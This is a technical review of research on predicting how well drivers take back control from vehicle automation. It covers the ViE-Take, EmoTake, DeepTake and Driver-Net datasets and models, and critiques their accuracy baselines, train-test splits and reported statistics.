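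Data from Gül and colleagues show how much a model's accuracy can depend on whether its training data include the driver. Their 23 participants drove a simulator in six induced states: normal, distracted, alert, stressed, relaxed and drowsy. A headband measured their pulse and brain activity. Randomly guessing the state would be right about 17 percent of the time.

| Input | Accuracy on familiar drivers | Accuracy on new drivers |
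|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 80.7% | 15.7% |
| Pulse and brain activity | 89.7% | 19.6% |
| Video | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| Car's movements | 52.1% | 40.8% |

For familiar drivers, the researchers trained the models on the first 70 percent of each recording and tested them on the last 15 percent. Most recordings lasted about five minutes and covered a single state, so a model could score well by identifying the recording. For example, the fit of the headband affects the strength of the pulse signal. When the researchers subtracted each ten-second segment's average level, the pulse model's accuracy doubled to 31.2 percent on new drivers but fell to 47.0 percent on familiar drivers. Much of the original accuracy on familiar drivers had come from the level of the signal rather than changes in the pulse.

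The video was a weak test of facial expression because the researchers shrank a view of the whole driver's seat to 48 by 48 pixels. The car's movements predicted emotion best for new drivers, but these participants were driving manually. When the automation is driving, it produces those movements, so they reveal almost nothing about the driver until after the takeover.

Liu's accuracy on new drivers was much higher, probably in part because there were fewer states to tell apart and because Liu used skin conductance, which the headband did not measure.

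Even so, published accuracies are often high. Wu and colleagues list 95.3 percent for detecting drowsiness from video and up to 99.7 percent for recognising distraction. Accuracies for emotion vary more. One face-based system reached only 66 percent, while another that combined a webcam with skin conductance and simulator data reached about 92 percent. Because only 19 of the 85 studies reported an F1 score, many of the accuracies could mask poor detection of rare states.

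The review gives no total for tests on unseen drivers, but it identifies one leave-one-driver-out result of 82 percent, for a system that estimated mental engagement from brain, heart and skin signals. Only 12 of the studies directly involved Level 3 automation, and the review does not give the number of tests done on real roads. It lists results of 97.8 percent for mental workload on an expressway and 83 percent for drowsiness on a highway, but neither state is an emotion.

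## ViE-Take: predicting takeovers from video, vehicle data and emotion

A model could learn directly which facial expressions, glances and postures precede a slow or clumsy takeover, without first inferring the driver's emotion. Wang and colleagues created the ViE-Take dataset to train and test such models. It combines video of drivers in different moods with data from a simulated car and labels for how each takeover went. They describe it as the first public dataset for studying how emotion affects takeovers.

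### Recording 252 takeovers

The 21 drivers, 12 men and 9 women aged 23 to 29, came from a university campus. They sat at a gaming wheel and pedals in front of a 120-inch screen and watched clips on a tablet while the car drove itself along a straight road at 60 km/h. After about three minutes, a voice said "Please Takeover!" and a pop-up window appeared. The driver pressed a button on the steering wheel to take control, avoided an obstacle in the lane, and pressed the button again 100 metres past it. Each driver did this three times in each of four moods, for a total of 252 takeovers. A $28.70 webcam filmed the driver's face and upper body.

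The takeover request came about 100 metres, or six seconds, before the obstacle. Drivers pressed the button after 1.66 seconds on average. At 16.7 m/s, the car travelled about 28 metres in that time, which left 72 metres and 4.3 seconds to avoid the obstacle. A driver who took 2.10 seconds still had 65 metres left, and hard braking on a dry road would stop the car in about 17 metres. A slow response alone would therefore rarely cause a crash in this experiment.

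The average is also about a second shorter than the 2.72 seconds in the pooled studies. The tablet was on a stand, so drivers had nothing to put down. They had trained for 20 minutes and met the same kind of obstacle 12 times, so they knew what to expect. Timing stopped at the button press, before they had to steer or brake.

Such a predictable hazard may limit what a model can learn. In a pilot study for *MUST*, Sheem, Cho and colleagues (2026) used simple stationary obstacles, and takeover measures and emotional responses varied little. The researchers replaced the obstacles with 13 more varied situations, including a pedestrian emerging from behind a bus stop and a parked car's door suddenly opening. A model trained on ViE-Take has not had to predict how drivers handle situations like these.

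### Choosing the clips

To induce the moods, Wang and colleagues collected 96 clips, mostly film scenes and short videos from social media. Six people judged whether each clip produced its intended mood, and the team kept the 71 clips that at least half the judges found effective. The cheerful clips included *Tom and Jerry*, the frightening ones showed disasters, and the relaxing ones showed travel scenes. The judges' agreement with their combined verdict was only 0.21 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although Wang and colleagues call the judges highly consistent.

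The drivers chose what to watch by swiping through an album for each mood. They generally found the short videos more effective than the film scenes. Among clips meant to cause fear or anger, they rated 64 percent of the short videos effective, compared with 17 percent of the film scenes. One driver said a familiar scene from *Spider-Man 2* had little emotional impact. Letting people choose is realistic, since drivers in real cars would also pick their own videos, but it means two drivers in the same mood group may have watched very different things.

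### Who supplied the labels

| Label | Who or what supplied it | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | The driver, after the takeover | 1 to 9 for each |
| Readiness | The driver, after the takeover | Ready or not ready |
| Takeover time | The simulator | Short (up to 1.22 s), medium (1.22–2.10 s) or long |
| Takeover quality | Four raters | Five levels, from loss of control to perfect |

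The quality ratings look reliable. The raters' agreement with their combined score (kappa) ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. These values are somewhat inflated because the combined score included each rater's own scores.

The mood labels are less straightforward, because drivers reported the intended mood in only 168 of the 252 takeovers. In another 52, they rated valence or arousal as exactly neutral, so those takeovers belong to none of the four mood groups. Neutral ratings were especially common after the mathematics lectures meant to bore drivers.

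Men and women also responded differently to the cheerful clips. Women reported a pleasant, excited mood 85 percent of the time and men only 47 percent, because many men felt relaxed instead. Wang and colleagues grouped the takeovers by reported mood, so men account for 71 percent of the pleasant, subdued group but only 42 percent of the pleasant, excited one. Every driver watched clips for all four moods, which should have kept differences between drivers out of the comparison. Regrouping by reported mood partly undid this, so differences between the mood groups could be partly due to which drivers were in each.

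### From video to prediction

Each example in the dataset is ten seconds long and contains five streams of data, four from the camera and one from the simulated car.

| Stream | Contents | Numbers per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Colour image, 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 |
| Eyes | Gaze direction and points around the eyes | 288 |
| Posture | Position of 12 points on the upper body | 24 |
| Head | Position and rotation | 6 |
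| Vehicle | Speed, throttle, brake and steering | 4 |

Software first finds the face and crops the image around it. This sometimes failed, and the team had to correct the mistakes by hand. In one case, the program picked out an observer sitting behind the driver. Other programs locate the eyes, head and upper body and record their positions as coordinates.

The team took 15 evenly spaced frames from ten seconds of video recorded at 30 frames per second, or one frame every two-thirds of a second. These gaps are long enough to miss many blinks. They are also coarse for predicting takeover time, since the "medium" category spans only 0.88 seconds.

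Next, each stream goes through an encoder, a network that reduces the raw numbers to a shorter list of useful features. The encoder for the face is ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network. The simplest model treats every frame separately, so it can detect that a driver is looking down, but not whether the head is rising or has been down for ten seconds.

A second version adds an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes the frames in order and carries information from each one to the next. This lets it represent movement, such as a driver gradually slumping in the seat.

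The model then has to combine the five streams. The simplest way is to join their features end to end. Attention adds a step that weights the streams according to what they contain. In simplified form, the combined features are

w₁ × face + w₂ × eyes + w₃ × head + w₄ × posture + w₅ × vehicle

where the model calculates the weights afresh for each example. If a driver's hand covers the face, the model could give the face less weight and the head and posture more. The last layer of the network converts the result into a score for each class, such as "ready" and "not ready", and the highest score is the prediction.

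Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the LSTM with a transformer and with two later variants, Reformer and Autoformer. A transformer compares every moment directly with every other instead of passing a memory from one moment to the next. A final model, labelled 3D, processes a stack of frames as a single block, so it analyses space and time together.

### The results

The table gives the average accuracy of each model. Readiness has two classes, takeover time three and takeover quality five.

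| Model | Readiness | Takeover time | Takeover quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frames | 67.46% | 54.76% | 42.06% |
| LSTM | 77.38% | 56.35% | 39.68% |
| LSTM with attention | 77.38% | 65.07% | 45.25% |
| Transformer | 79.78% | 52.38% | 48.05% |
| Reformer | 77.02% | 57.16% | 44.49% |
| Autoformer | 73.83% | 46.03% | 45.23% |
| 3D | 75.00% | 49.17% | 38.75% |

Processing the frames in order helped most with predicting readiness. The LSTM classified 195 of the 252 takeovers correctly, compared with 170 for the model that treated frames separately. Adding attention raised the number of correct takeover time predictions from 142 to 164, but did not improve accuracy on readiness.

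The best results, 79.78, 65.07 and 48.05 percent, come from two different models. The transformer did best on readiness and quality but got only about half of the takeover times right. A car running only one of these models would therefore fall below the best figure on at least one outcome. Picking the best of seven results for each outcome also favours lucky ones. With 252 takeovers, an accuracy near 80 percent has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the transformer's lead of six correct predictions over the LSTM on readiness means little.

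### What guessing would achieve

Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting takeover performance from video is feasible, and note that choosing among five quality levels is hard. But five levels would make guessing hard only if they were about equally common, so the models should be judged by whether they do better than always guessing the most common level.

Wang and colleagues report that takeover times follow a bell curve. If so, about 68 percent of the times are medium, and always guessing "medium" would beat all seven models, the best of which scored 65.07 percent.

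However, the class shares they publish do not fit a bell curve well. They report that 42.03 percent of takeovers in the pleasant, subdued group were short, that 44.68 percent in the unpleasant, excited group were medium, and that 26.83 percent in the unpleasant, subdued group were long. Their table of moods gives the size of each group, so these percentages convert to 29 of 69, 21 of 47 and 11 of 41 takeovers. At least 66 of the 157 takeovers in these groups were therefore not medium:

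29 + (47 − 21) + 11 = 66

At most 58 percent of these takeovers were medium. For the whole dataset to reach 68 percent, about 85 percent of the other 95 takeovers would have to be medium. That seems unlikely, especially because Wang and colleagues also report relatively many short times among drivers in pleasant, excited moods. Sheem's takeover times had a long tail of slow responses, so they did not follow a bell curve either.

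The best model beats always guessing "medium" by at least seven points if medium times make up 58 percent or less of the total, but does worse than that guess if they make up 68 percent. The published figures aren't enough to determine which share is correct.

The best available guide for readiness and quality is *EmoTake* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group. It used a very similar simulator and nearly the same clips with 26 drivers, who completed 312 takeovers. Both papers report an average takeover time of 1.66 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.44, and their figures for agreement between raters match to three decimal places. The two datasets may therefore share some takeovers or labels.

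In EmoTake, drivers said they were not ready in 74.9 percent of takeovers, and 48 percent of takeovers were at the second-best quality level, imprecise control. If ViE-Take has similar shares, its best readiness model scores only five percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer, and its best quality model, at 48.05 percent, scores about the same as that baseline.

The LSTM with attention predicted quality less accurately than always guessing a level that made up 48 percent of the data. But its weighted F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.31 for the guess, so it had probably learned something about quality. For readiness, the transformer's weighted F1 was 0.709. If 79.78 percent of drivers had given the same answer, always predicting that answer would have matched the transformer's accuracy and scored 0.708. This could be a coincidence, because the transformer's results for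 the individual moods do not fit such a simple strategy. But it is a reason not to treat the transformer as the best readiness model just because it was the most accurate. The LSTM with attention was slightly less accurate but had a much higher weighted F1, 0.798.

EmoTake also raises doubts about what the readiness label means. Three quarters of drivers' answers were "not ready", yet raters put only one takeover in the worst category, which covers collisions and loss of control. Either the drivers coped well despite feeling unprepared, or many of them were describing how startled they felt.

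### How the models were tested

The ViE-Take paper does not explain how the team divided the takeovers between training and testing. The accuracies offer a clue, because most of the averages correspond to a whole number of takeovers out of 252. The LSTM's 77.38 percent, for example, is 195 of 252. The team therefore seems to have scored most models on every takeover in the dataset. (The 3D model's results fit 240 takeovers, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

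This would happen with cross-validation, because every takeover is tested once. It would also happen if the team had tested the models on their own training examples, but then the scores wouldn't show how well the models predict new takeovers. Cross-validation seems more likely, since networks this large can often memorise a few hundred examples, and would then have scored close to 100 percent on them.

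Even with cross-validation, it would be unclear whether the team kept each driver's takeovers in the same fold. With a random split, the model could learn to recognise individual drivers, because the training data would usually include most of a driver's other 11 takeovers, some from a few minutes earlier in the same mood. Gu and colleagues kept drivers separate in EmoTake, using five-fold cross-validation. The ViE-Take team may have done the same, but they do not report it.

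Keeping training and test drivers separate normally lowers accuracy, yet EmoTake's scores are far higher than ViE-Take's. EmoTake's model was 91.74 percent accurate for readiness, 88.55 percent for takeover time and 81.71 percent for quality. One reason may be that it uses 35 numbers per frame to describe facial muscle movements, whereas the ViE-Take models must learn from almost 200,000 pixel values, which is difficult with 252 examples. Wang and colleagues suggest using facial muscle movements in future work. Even so, a gap of more than 30 percentage points on quality is surprisingly large for such similar experiments.

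The timing of the ten-second recording matters even more, because a useful warning has to come before the driver takes over. The model should therefore use only data from before the takeover request. The ViE-Take paper gives the length of the recording but not when it starts or ends. Participants in EmoTake learned that the researchers would keep the ten seconds "before the takeover", which could mean before the request or before the button press.

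If the recording ends when the driver presses the button, the model could estimate the takeover time from a response that had largely finished. For example, a driver who takes 2.4 seconds might look up after one second, so the last 1.4 seconds of video would show them already facing the road, while a driver who takes one second will barely have looked up. If the recording continues into the manoeuvre, the model's input could include the driver braking or swerving, which would already show some of the outcome it is meant to predict.

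Before the takeover request, the automation was driving in a straight line at a steady 60 km/h, so the speed, throttle, brake and steering should have been almost the same for every driver. Either the vehicle data gave the models almost no useful information, or the recordings include the driver's own actions.

All the models in the results table used vehicle data, although Wang and colleagues present their findings as evidence that video alone is enough. If the recordings end before the takeover request, the claim may be fair in practice. To test it, the team would need to retrain the models without the vehicle data.

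The answers to these questions are not on the ViE-Take project page, but university researchers can get the data and code for free by applying by email. Another team could then count the classes, separate the drivers and cut off each recording at the takeover request.

### Does emotion improve the predictions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that information about emotion helps predict takeovers, because the models' accuracy differed between moods. But none of the models received the drivers' mood ratings, which the team used only afterwards to sort the results. The difference shows that some mood groups were easier to classify, not that information about emotion helped.

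The table shows the accuracy in each mood, using the model with the best average for each outcome.

| Reported mood | Takeovers | Readiness (transformer) | Time (LSTM with attention) | Quality (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, excited | 43 | 97.67% | 60.47% | 34.88% |
| Unpleasant, excited | 47 | 80.85% | 70.21% | 65.96% |
| Pleasant, subdued | 69 | 76.81% | 63.76% | 47.83% |
| Unpleasant, subdued | 41 | 70.73% | 70.73% | 41.46% |

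Wang and colleagues write that nearly all the highest results were in the pleasant, excited group, and suggest that happy, excited people are the most expressive. That group had the highest results for readiness with all seven models, but for takeover time and quality it had the highest in only half of the 14 comparisons. In the table above, it has the lowest accuracy for both time and quality.

A simpler explanation for the readiness result is that nearly everyone in this group gave the same answer. The model that treats frames separately was 88.37 percent accurate for these drivers, with a weighted F1 of 0.93. With 43 takeovers, a gap that large between weighted F1 and accuracy is possible only if almost all the takeovers belong to one class. Always predicting that class would then be about 98 percent accurate or better, at least matching every model.

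This inference relies on the published F1 scores, and at least one of them is wrong or was calculated with a different formula from the one in the paper. The transformer classified 42 of the 43 takeovers correctly, so its weighted F1 should be at least 0.96, but the published score is 0.685.

One way to test whether emotion data improves prediction would be to train the same model with and without the mood ratings, then test both versions on new drivers. *Emotion-Aware Takeover Performance Prediction System in Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2023), a forerunner by Wang, Gu and Ren, reports preliminary experiments confirming that emotions help. EmoTake comes closer to a controlled comparison. When Gu and colleagues removed facial muscle movements from their model, accuracy fell from 91.74 to 87.17 percent for readiness, from 88.50 to 81.53 percent for takeover time, and from 81.71 to 77.17 percent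 for quality.

These losses suggest that the face contains useful information, but not necessarily about emotion. The facial measurements include blinking, which could indicate sleepiness. Removing eye movements reduced accuracy for readiness and quality nearly as much as removing the facial data, and removing posture also reduced accuracy. A driver absorbed in a video may have a still face, a fixed gaze and a slumped posture whatever their mood. To separate emotion from absorption, researchers could compare clips that hold attention equally well but produce different feelings.

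### How mood related to the takeovers

The recordings also link drivers' emotions to how ready they felt and how they took over. Drivers in subdued moods, especially pleasant ones, more often said they had been ready, while drivers in excited moods tended to say they had not. Short takeover times were more common in pleasant moods, and long ones in unpleasant moods. Takeover quality was best in the pleasant, subdued group and worst in the two unpleasant groups, where some takeovers ended in collisions.

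Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers in unpleasant moods did worse because they responded later and ran out of time. The distances make this doubtful, since a driver who pressed the button at 2.10 seconds instead of 1.22 lost less than 15 metres and still had 65 metres left. Poor judgement or rough handling after the button press is a more likely cause. This would fit the earlier experiments in which drivers' state seemed to affect how well they controlled the car more than how quickly they responded.

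The two papers from this group disagree on several of these patterns, despite their similar set-ups.

| | ViE-Take | EmoTake |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, subdued drivers | Highest share of short takeover times | Slower than pleasant, excited drivers |
| Unpleasant, excited drivers | Among the worst for quality | Better quality than pleasant, excited drivers |
| Valence and minimum time to collision | Correlation of −0.24 | Correlation of −0.16 |
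| Arousal and steering angle | Correlation of −0.18 | Correlation of −0.21 |

The disagreement about takeover quality would matter most to a carmaker. ViE-Take suggests that a car should watch for frightened and angry drivers. EmoTake points instead to cheerful, excited drivers, and Gu and colleagues suggest calming them with natural scenery. If the two datasets overlap, the contradiction is even harder to explain, because a modest change in the takeovers included would have reversed the finding.

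The correlations agree better. In both papers, drivers steered less sharply when arousal was higher, and the minimum time to collision was shorter when valence was more positive, so the car came closer to a crash. Wang and colleagues suggest that their negative correlation between valence and minimum time to collision may reflect a positive influence of emotion on safety, but the negative sign indicates the opposite. Gu and colleagues interpret the same pattern as a higher risk of collision, which is more natural. The averages in Du's film experiment showed the same pattern, though not significantly.

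But a smaller margin does not necessarily mean a worse takeover, since raters may prefer a smooth lane change to hard braking that leaves more room. This could explain why the pleasant, subdued drivers in ViE-Take received the best ratings even though pleasant moods went with smaller margins. The correlation between valence and margin is also weak. At −0.24, it accounts for about 6 percent of the variation (0.24² ≈ 0.06), so valence would be of little use for predicting an individual driver's margin.

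The reported p-value, below .005, overstates the evidence for even this weak relationship. Each driver supplied 12 takeovers, with the three in each mood coming one after another, so they are not independent. If each set of three carried only as much information as a single takeover, the experiment would have 84 observations instead of 252, and the p-value for a correlation of −0.24 would be about .03. Wang and colleagues also tested valence and arousal against five driving measures each. A Bonferroni correction for these ten correlations would lower the significance threshold to .005, which a p-value of .03 would not meet.

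## Predicting takeovers in the laboratory from gaze, posture and vehicle signals

It is unclear whether ViE-Take's recordings stop before the takeover request, a question that applies to every model that predicts takeovers. A forecast made beforehand would let the car issue the request earlier or more insistently, but one made afterwards can at most help with the steering.

### What each signal shows, and when

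Throughout the drive, an eye tracker can record where the driver looks, how often the eyes jump, how often the driver blinks and how wide the pupils are. A driver who has glanced up at the road regularly should already know roughly what the traffic is doing, and so have less to work out after a takeover request. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light.

Drivers may look at the road and still miss what is on it. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel is only weakly related to a safe takeover. Cameras would be more informative if they could identify which object the driver looked at, but this is difficult. The model in *TransGaze-Object* (2026), which combines images of the driver's face and the street, identifies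 the correct object 60 percent of the time in real driving, and less often when the object is small.

Head direction is easier to film than gaze and serves as a rough substitute. It fails when a driver looks up from a tablet by moving only the eyes.

Hands and posture show what the driver would have to change before driving. In the pooled studies, holding a device adds more than a second to takeover time, so a camera that detects a phone in the driver's hand before the request detects one of the largest known causes of delay. After the request, the same camera records the hands moving to the wheel, which is already part of the response.

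Heart and skin signals can also be recorded before a takeover, and should predict the driver's response because they change with stress and mental load. Heart rate is more informative over a longer recording, while skin conductance has both a level that changes slowly and brief rises that follow particular events.

The car's motion becomes useful only after the driver's first input, when it is the most direct evidence of control. Sun and colleagues built a model that predicts driving from this motion. They trained a simulated driver by trial and error on a virtual highway and gave it three adjustable human limits: it misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that approach fast, and acts after a delay of up to two seconds. When a person takes over, the program runs many copies of this driver with different limits. It favours the copies whose driving best matches what the person has just done,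 then runs them forward to predict the next few seconds.

In a simulator study with 41 people, this method detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than a version that did not adapt to the driver. It could help a car decide when to correct a bad swerve, but it has no data to use until the person starts driving.

The traffic scene is the only source that involves no measurement of the driver. Cameras, radar and maps can show how many vehicles are nearby, whether the driver will need to change lanes, and how much time is left. Any model that monitors the driver ought to predict takeovers better than one that uses only this information.

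### The 2020 random forest

*Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combined two simulator experiments, with usable data from 129 drivers and 828 takeovers. While the car drove itself, the drivers played an easier or harder memory game on a tablet. Cameras tracked their eyes, a clip on the earlobe measured their pulse, and electrodes on the left foot measured skin conductance. The team summarized each takeover in 37 measurements, three of which described the situation: oncoming traffic, time budget, and whether the driver had to change lanes.

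A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the takeovers, and each of its branches uses a measurement selected from a small random subset. The forest combines the trees' votes, so the result depends less on any one tree.

The prediction target was takeover quality, judged from the driving. A takeover counted as bad if the driver crashed, or if takeover time or maximum acceleration was more than two standard deviations above average. Unusual wandering within the lane also counted as bad if the driver had to stay in that lane, as did an unusually short minimum time to collision if the driver had to change lanes. These criteria gave 109 bad takeovers and 719 good ones.

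Du and colleagues tried recordings of 1 to 30 seconds, all ending at the takeover request. They recommended three seconds, though several longer recordings worked about as well. They tested the model only on drivers whose data they had not used to train it. Its accuracy was 84.3 percent, below the 86.8 percent they would have got by always guessing "good".

The published recall of 63.9 percent looks as if the model caught nearly two thirds of the bad takeovers. But that would not fit the accuracy. The figures agree if the recall is an average over the two classes:

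(recall for bad + recall for good) ÷ 2 = 0.639

(109 × recall for bad + 719 × recall for good) ÷ 828 = 0.843

The solution is a recall of about 0.36 for bad takeovers and 0.92 for good ones. The model therefore caught about 39 of the 109 bad takeovers and wrongly flagged about 60 good ones. The published precision of 64.5 percent is consistent with these estimates. The model still does better than always predicting "good", which would catch no bad takeovers and have an average F1 of 0.46.

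| Inputs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 75.8% | 0.611 |
| Gaze, heart and skin only | 77.0% | 0.563 |
| Situation and gaze | 81.8% | 0.615 |
| Everything | 84.3% | 0.640 |

Three facts about the situation gave a higher F1 than all the driver measurements combined. Similar arithmetic suggests that the situation-only model caught roughly 50 to 60 of the bad takeovers and raised nearly 150 false alarms. Adding the driver's signals removed more than half of those false alarms, but the model also seems to have caught fewer bad takeovers. A different alarm threshold would shift that balance. As published, the results support using body signals to avoid needless warnings more than to find extra drivers in trouble.

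### DeepTake

A year later, *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) reported much higher scores with a small neural network. The study recruited 20 drivers aged 18 to 30 and analysed data from 17, each of whom went through 45 events. The inputs covered the ten seconds before the takeover request and included eye movements, pulse, skin conductance, the car's speed and position, and what the driver was doing (talking, using a phone, reading or solving arithmetic problems). A questionnaire added the driver's gender, stress and perceived workload.

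| Target | Classes | DeepTake | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Driver responds or not | 96% | 92% |
| Takeover time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6–6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Takeover quality | Three levels of sideways movement | 83% | 82% |

With five classes of takeover time instead of three, accuracy fell to 77 percent.

Only 18 of each driver's 45 events were genuine hazards with an alarm. Another 18 were false alarms, and in nine the car failed to warn of a real hazard. The team rated takeover quality "low" if the car moved less than 3.5 metres sideways, the width of a lane. This threshold makes sense when an obstacle is blocking the road, but after a false alarm the driver should stay in the lane. The team does not explain in the paper how it labelled those cases. The type of alarm was not an input, but the distance to the hazard was, and it could have revealed which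 alarms were false if they had no hazard to measure.

Steering angles before the takeover request ranged from −180 to 114 degrees. These angles are large for a car driving itself along a highway, so some recordings may include manual driving.

DeepTake's scores are hard to check because the paper gives no class sizes. Pakdamanian and colleagues evened out the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones. Du's team did this only to the training data, but the DeepTake paper does not make clear whether its test data also contained artificial examples. The paper describes a random split of the data, but also a check that each driver appeared in only one group. If that check covered every result, the model was tested on new drivers, though a 15 percent test set would have included only two or three of the 17 participants.

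### Driver-Net and the experts' eye

Rezaei and Azarmi's newer *Driver-Net* (2025) uses only cameras. They filmed 30 drivers in a real Jaguar inside the University of Leeds's moving simulator. One camera faced the driver, one filmed the hands from over the shoulder, and one filmed the whole body from the passenger side. The dataset has 540 clips from each camera, 1,620 in all, each lasting 10 to 25 seconds.

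The model processes the three video views along two paths. One applies a video network to the views directly. The other uses separate programs to extract the driver's head angle, joint positions and hand location, then tracks how these change. A final network combines the two paths and classifies the driver as ready or not ready.

| Input | Accuracy on the test videos |
|---|---|
| Head angles | 43.2% |
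| Hand positions | 69.3% |
| Body posture | 71.1% |
| Head, hands and posture | 86.9% |
| Video from the three cameras | 88.0% |
| Everything | 95.1% |

When the researchers instead split the whole dataset into five parts and tested on each in turn, accuracy was 95.4 percent. (The abstract gives "up to 95.8%", but in the results that figure is the precision.)

Drivers were ready in 654 of the 1,620 videos, but about 613 of those went into the training set. That left about 41 "ready" videos among the 398 used for testing, so always answering "not ready" would be right about 89.7 percent of the time. Only the combined model did better. The five-part test is more informative because "not ready" makes up only 59.6 percent of the full dataset, and the model's accuracy was far above that.

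The researchers do not report keeping each driver's clips in only one of the training and evaluation sets. With 18 clips per person on average, the model could have learned how particular people sit. Each moment should also supply three videos, but the number of training videos, 1,222, is not divisible by three. If the researchers counted each camera's video separately, videos of at least one moment ended up in both sets.

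A bigger limitation is that the model's target is a judgment by two experts. They watched the clips and decided whether the driver was ready at the last frame, about two seconds after a takeover request. The model uses the final 1.6 seconds, so its input starts after the request, when a driver who is going to respond may already be putting the tablet down. The experts had watched the same movements before judging readiness.

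A score of 95 percent means that software can reproduce a human observer's impression of a driver. The model takes only 62 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run in a car. But Rezaei and Azarmi did not test whether the "ready" drivers went on to take over well. Some of the clips show people driving manually, with no automation to take over from.

### How body signals connect to the response

If a racing pulse does predict a slow takeover, it might do so directly or because it reflects something else, such as mental load. Wang, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the ViE-Take team) tried to separate these possibilities in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles* (2025). Their 42 drivers, aged 23 to 53, each took back control 21 times with ten seconds' warning, at a motorway exit, at an accident or in fog.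 Before each takeover, they did a memory, counting or navigation task aloud, or no task. Sensors recorded heart, breathing, skin and eye signals for two minutes before each request, and questionnaires measured workload and trust in the automation.

The researchers analysed 812 takeovers with a structural equation model, which estimates the strength of a specified set of links between variables all at once, in standard deviations. No body or gaze signal had a significant direct link to takeover time or quality. The signals were linked to the takeover only through workload and trust. More trusting drivers took longer to respond but handled the car more smoothly. Drivers with a higher workload also responded more slowly, but workload had no clear link to quality.

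Eye activity had the strongest connection to takeover time. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives its total effect:

(0.29 × 0.137) + (0.08 × 0.202) ≈ 0.056

The first product is the effect through trust, and the second is the effect through workload. A driver whose eye activity was one standard deviation above average would be expected to take 0.056 standard deviations longer to take over. That is about 0.07 seconds if individual takeover times have a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds, as in several other experiments. The effects of heart, breathing and skin signals were smaller, at 0.02 standard deviations or less.

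This is hard to reconcile with Du's random forest, in which brief rises in skin conductance were the most useful measurements. The difference may come from the recordings, since an average over two minutes smooths out a reaction that lasts a few seconds, and Du's model used only the last three seconds. The tasks also differed. Talking leaves the eyes free, so gaze could not show who was absorbed in a screen.

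The direction of the arrows is also an assumption. Drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover, though they were told to think back to the time before it, so a smooth takeover could have raised their trust. Wang and colleagues write that all the measures of fit were acceptable, but the comparative fit index, at 0.931, is below the 0.95 minimum in their own table. Their finding that takeover time did not predict takeover quality is less surprising, since earlier experiments also found that drivers who took over quickly did not necessarily do it well.

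### The hazard against the driver

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) compared the effect of the hazard with that of the driver's mental load. In a simulator at Villanova University, 38 drivers each faced six takeovers. In three, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other three a crashed or stationary car blocked the left lane. Before each kind of hazard, drivers had no task in one run, held a conversation in another and played a spoken memory game in a third. A wristband measured pulse and skin conductance, and a sensor pad on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

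The table gives the model's estimates for drivers with no task.

| | Pedestrian | Crashed car |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the manoeuvre | 15.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Average deceleration | 3.3 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| Separate braking actions | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The 6.5-second difference in manoeuvre length has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.9 seconds. With a pedestrian in the road, the conversation shortened the manoeuvre by 0.4 seconds and the memory game lengthened it by 0.05 seconds, but neither effect was significant. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard is the main influence on how people take over.

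The length of the manoeuvre runs from the driver's first input until the hazard is cleared, so it differs from takeover time and depends partly on where the pedestrian walks. A careful driver who slows to a stop may take longer than a reckless one who swerves past. As the researchers point out, the pedestrian also consistently came before the crashed car, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the car. The intervals for the two tasks include effects of more than two seconds in either direction. A task that takes the eyes off the road, such as watching a film or using a phone, might have made more difference.

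The tasks had some effect on braking, but it was not harmful. Drivers who had been talking kept a steadier speed around the crashed car than those who had done no task.

Surprisingly, drivers reported less mental effort with the memory game than with no task. They also had fewer skin responses, about 4.9 per drive with no task and 2.0 with the game. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself demanding, and that a light task might keep drivers in a more stable state. The skin data are weak support for this idea, because the tasks made no significant difference to the number of responses per minute. The lower totals may only mean that the recordings with a task were shorter.

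The heart data look unreliable. The typical change from one heartbeat interval to the next averaged 195 milliseconds with no task, while DeepTake lists values of 25 to 43 milliseconds for the same measure. Missed beats or wristband movement could produce a gap that large, and would hide any real effect of the tasks.

The experiment was designed to test whether these signals were associated with how drivers took over, but the paper doesn't report that analysis, and gaze is covered in a companion paper. The results show that hazards change the manoeuvre more than two spoken tasks do. It is still unclear whether pulse or skin measurements would improve a prediction that already accounts for the hazard, and Du's comparison of inputs is still the better evidence on that question.

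### Why the scores cannot be ranked

On accuracy alone, Driver-Net beats the random forest by more than ten points. Pakdamanian and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they write that DeepTake outperforms earlier work. Du and colleagues decline to make such comparisons, arguing that the models perform different tasks.

| Model | What it predicts | Input | Most common class | New drivers in the test? |
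|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Good or bad driving | 3 s before the request | 86.8% | Yes |
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | Response, time and sideways movement | 10 s before the request | Not reported | Apparently |
| Rezaei and Azarmi | Experts' verdict | 1.6 s, after the request | 59.6%, or about 90% in the fixed test | Not reported |

A difference in any one column can change a score by more than the gap between the models. Du's team also built a random forest that predicted drivers' own ratings of their takeovers, and DeepTake reports its accuracy as 70 percent. If about half the drivers in that study rated themselves "good", 70 percent would be a better result than 84.3 percent, because it would be well above the accuracy of always guessing the most common rating, whereas 84.3 percent is below the same baseline for its own data.

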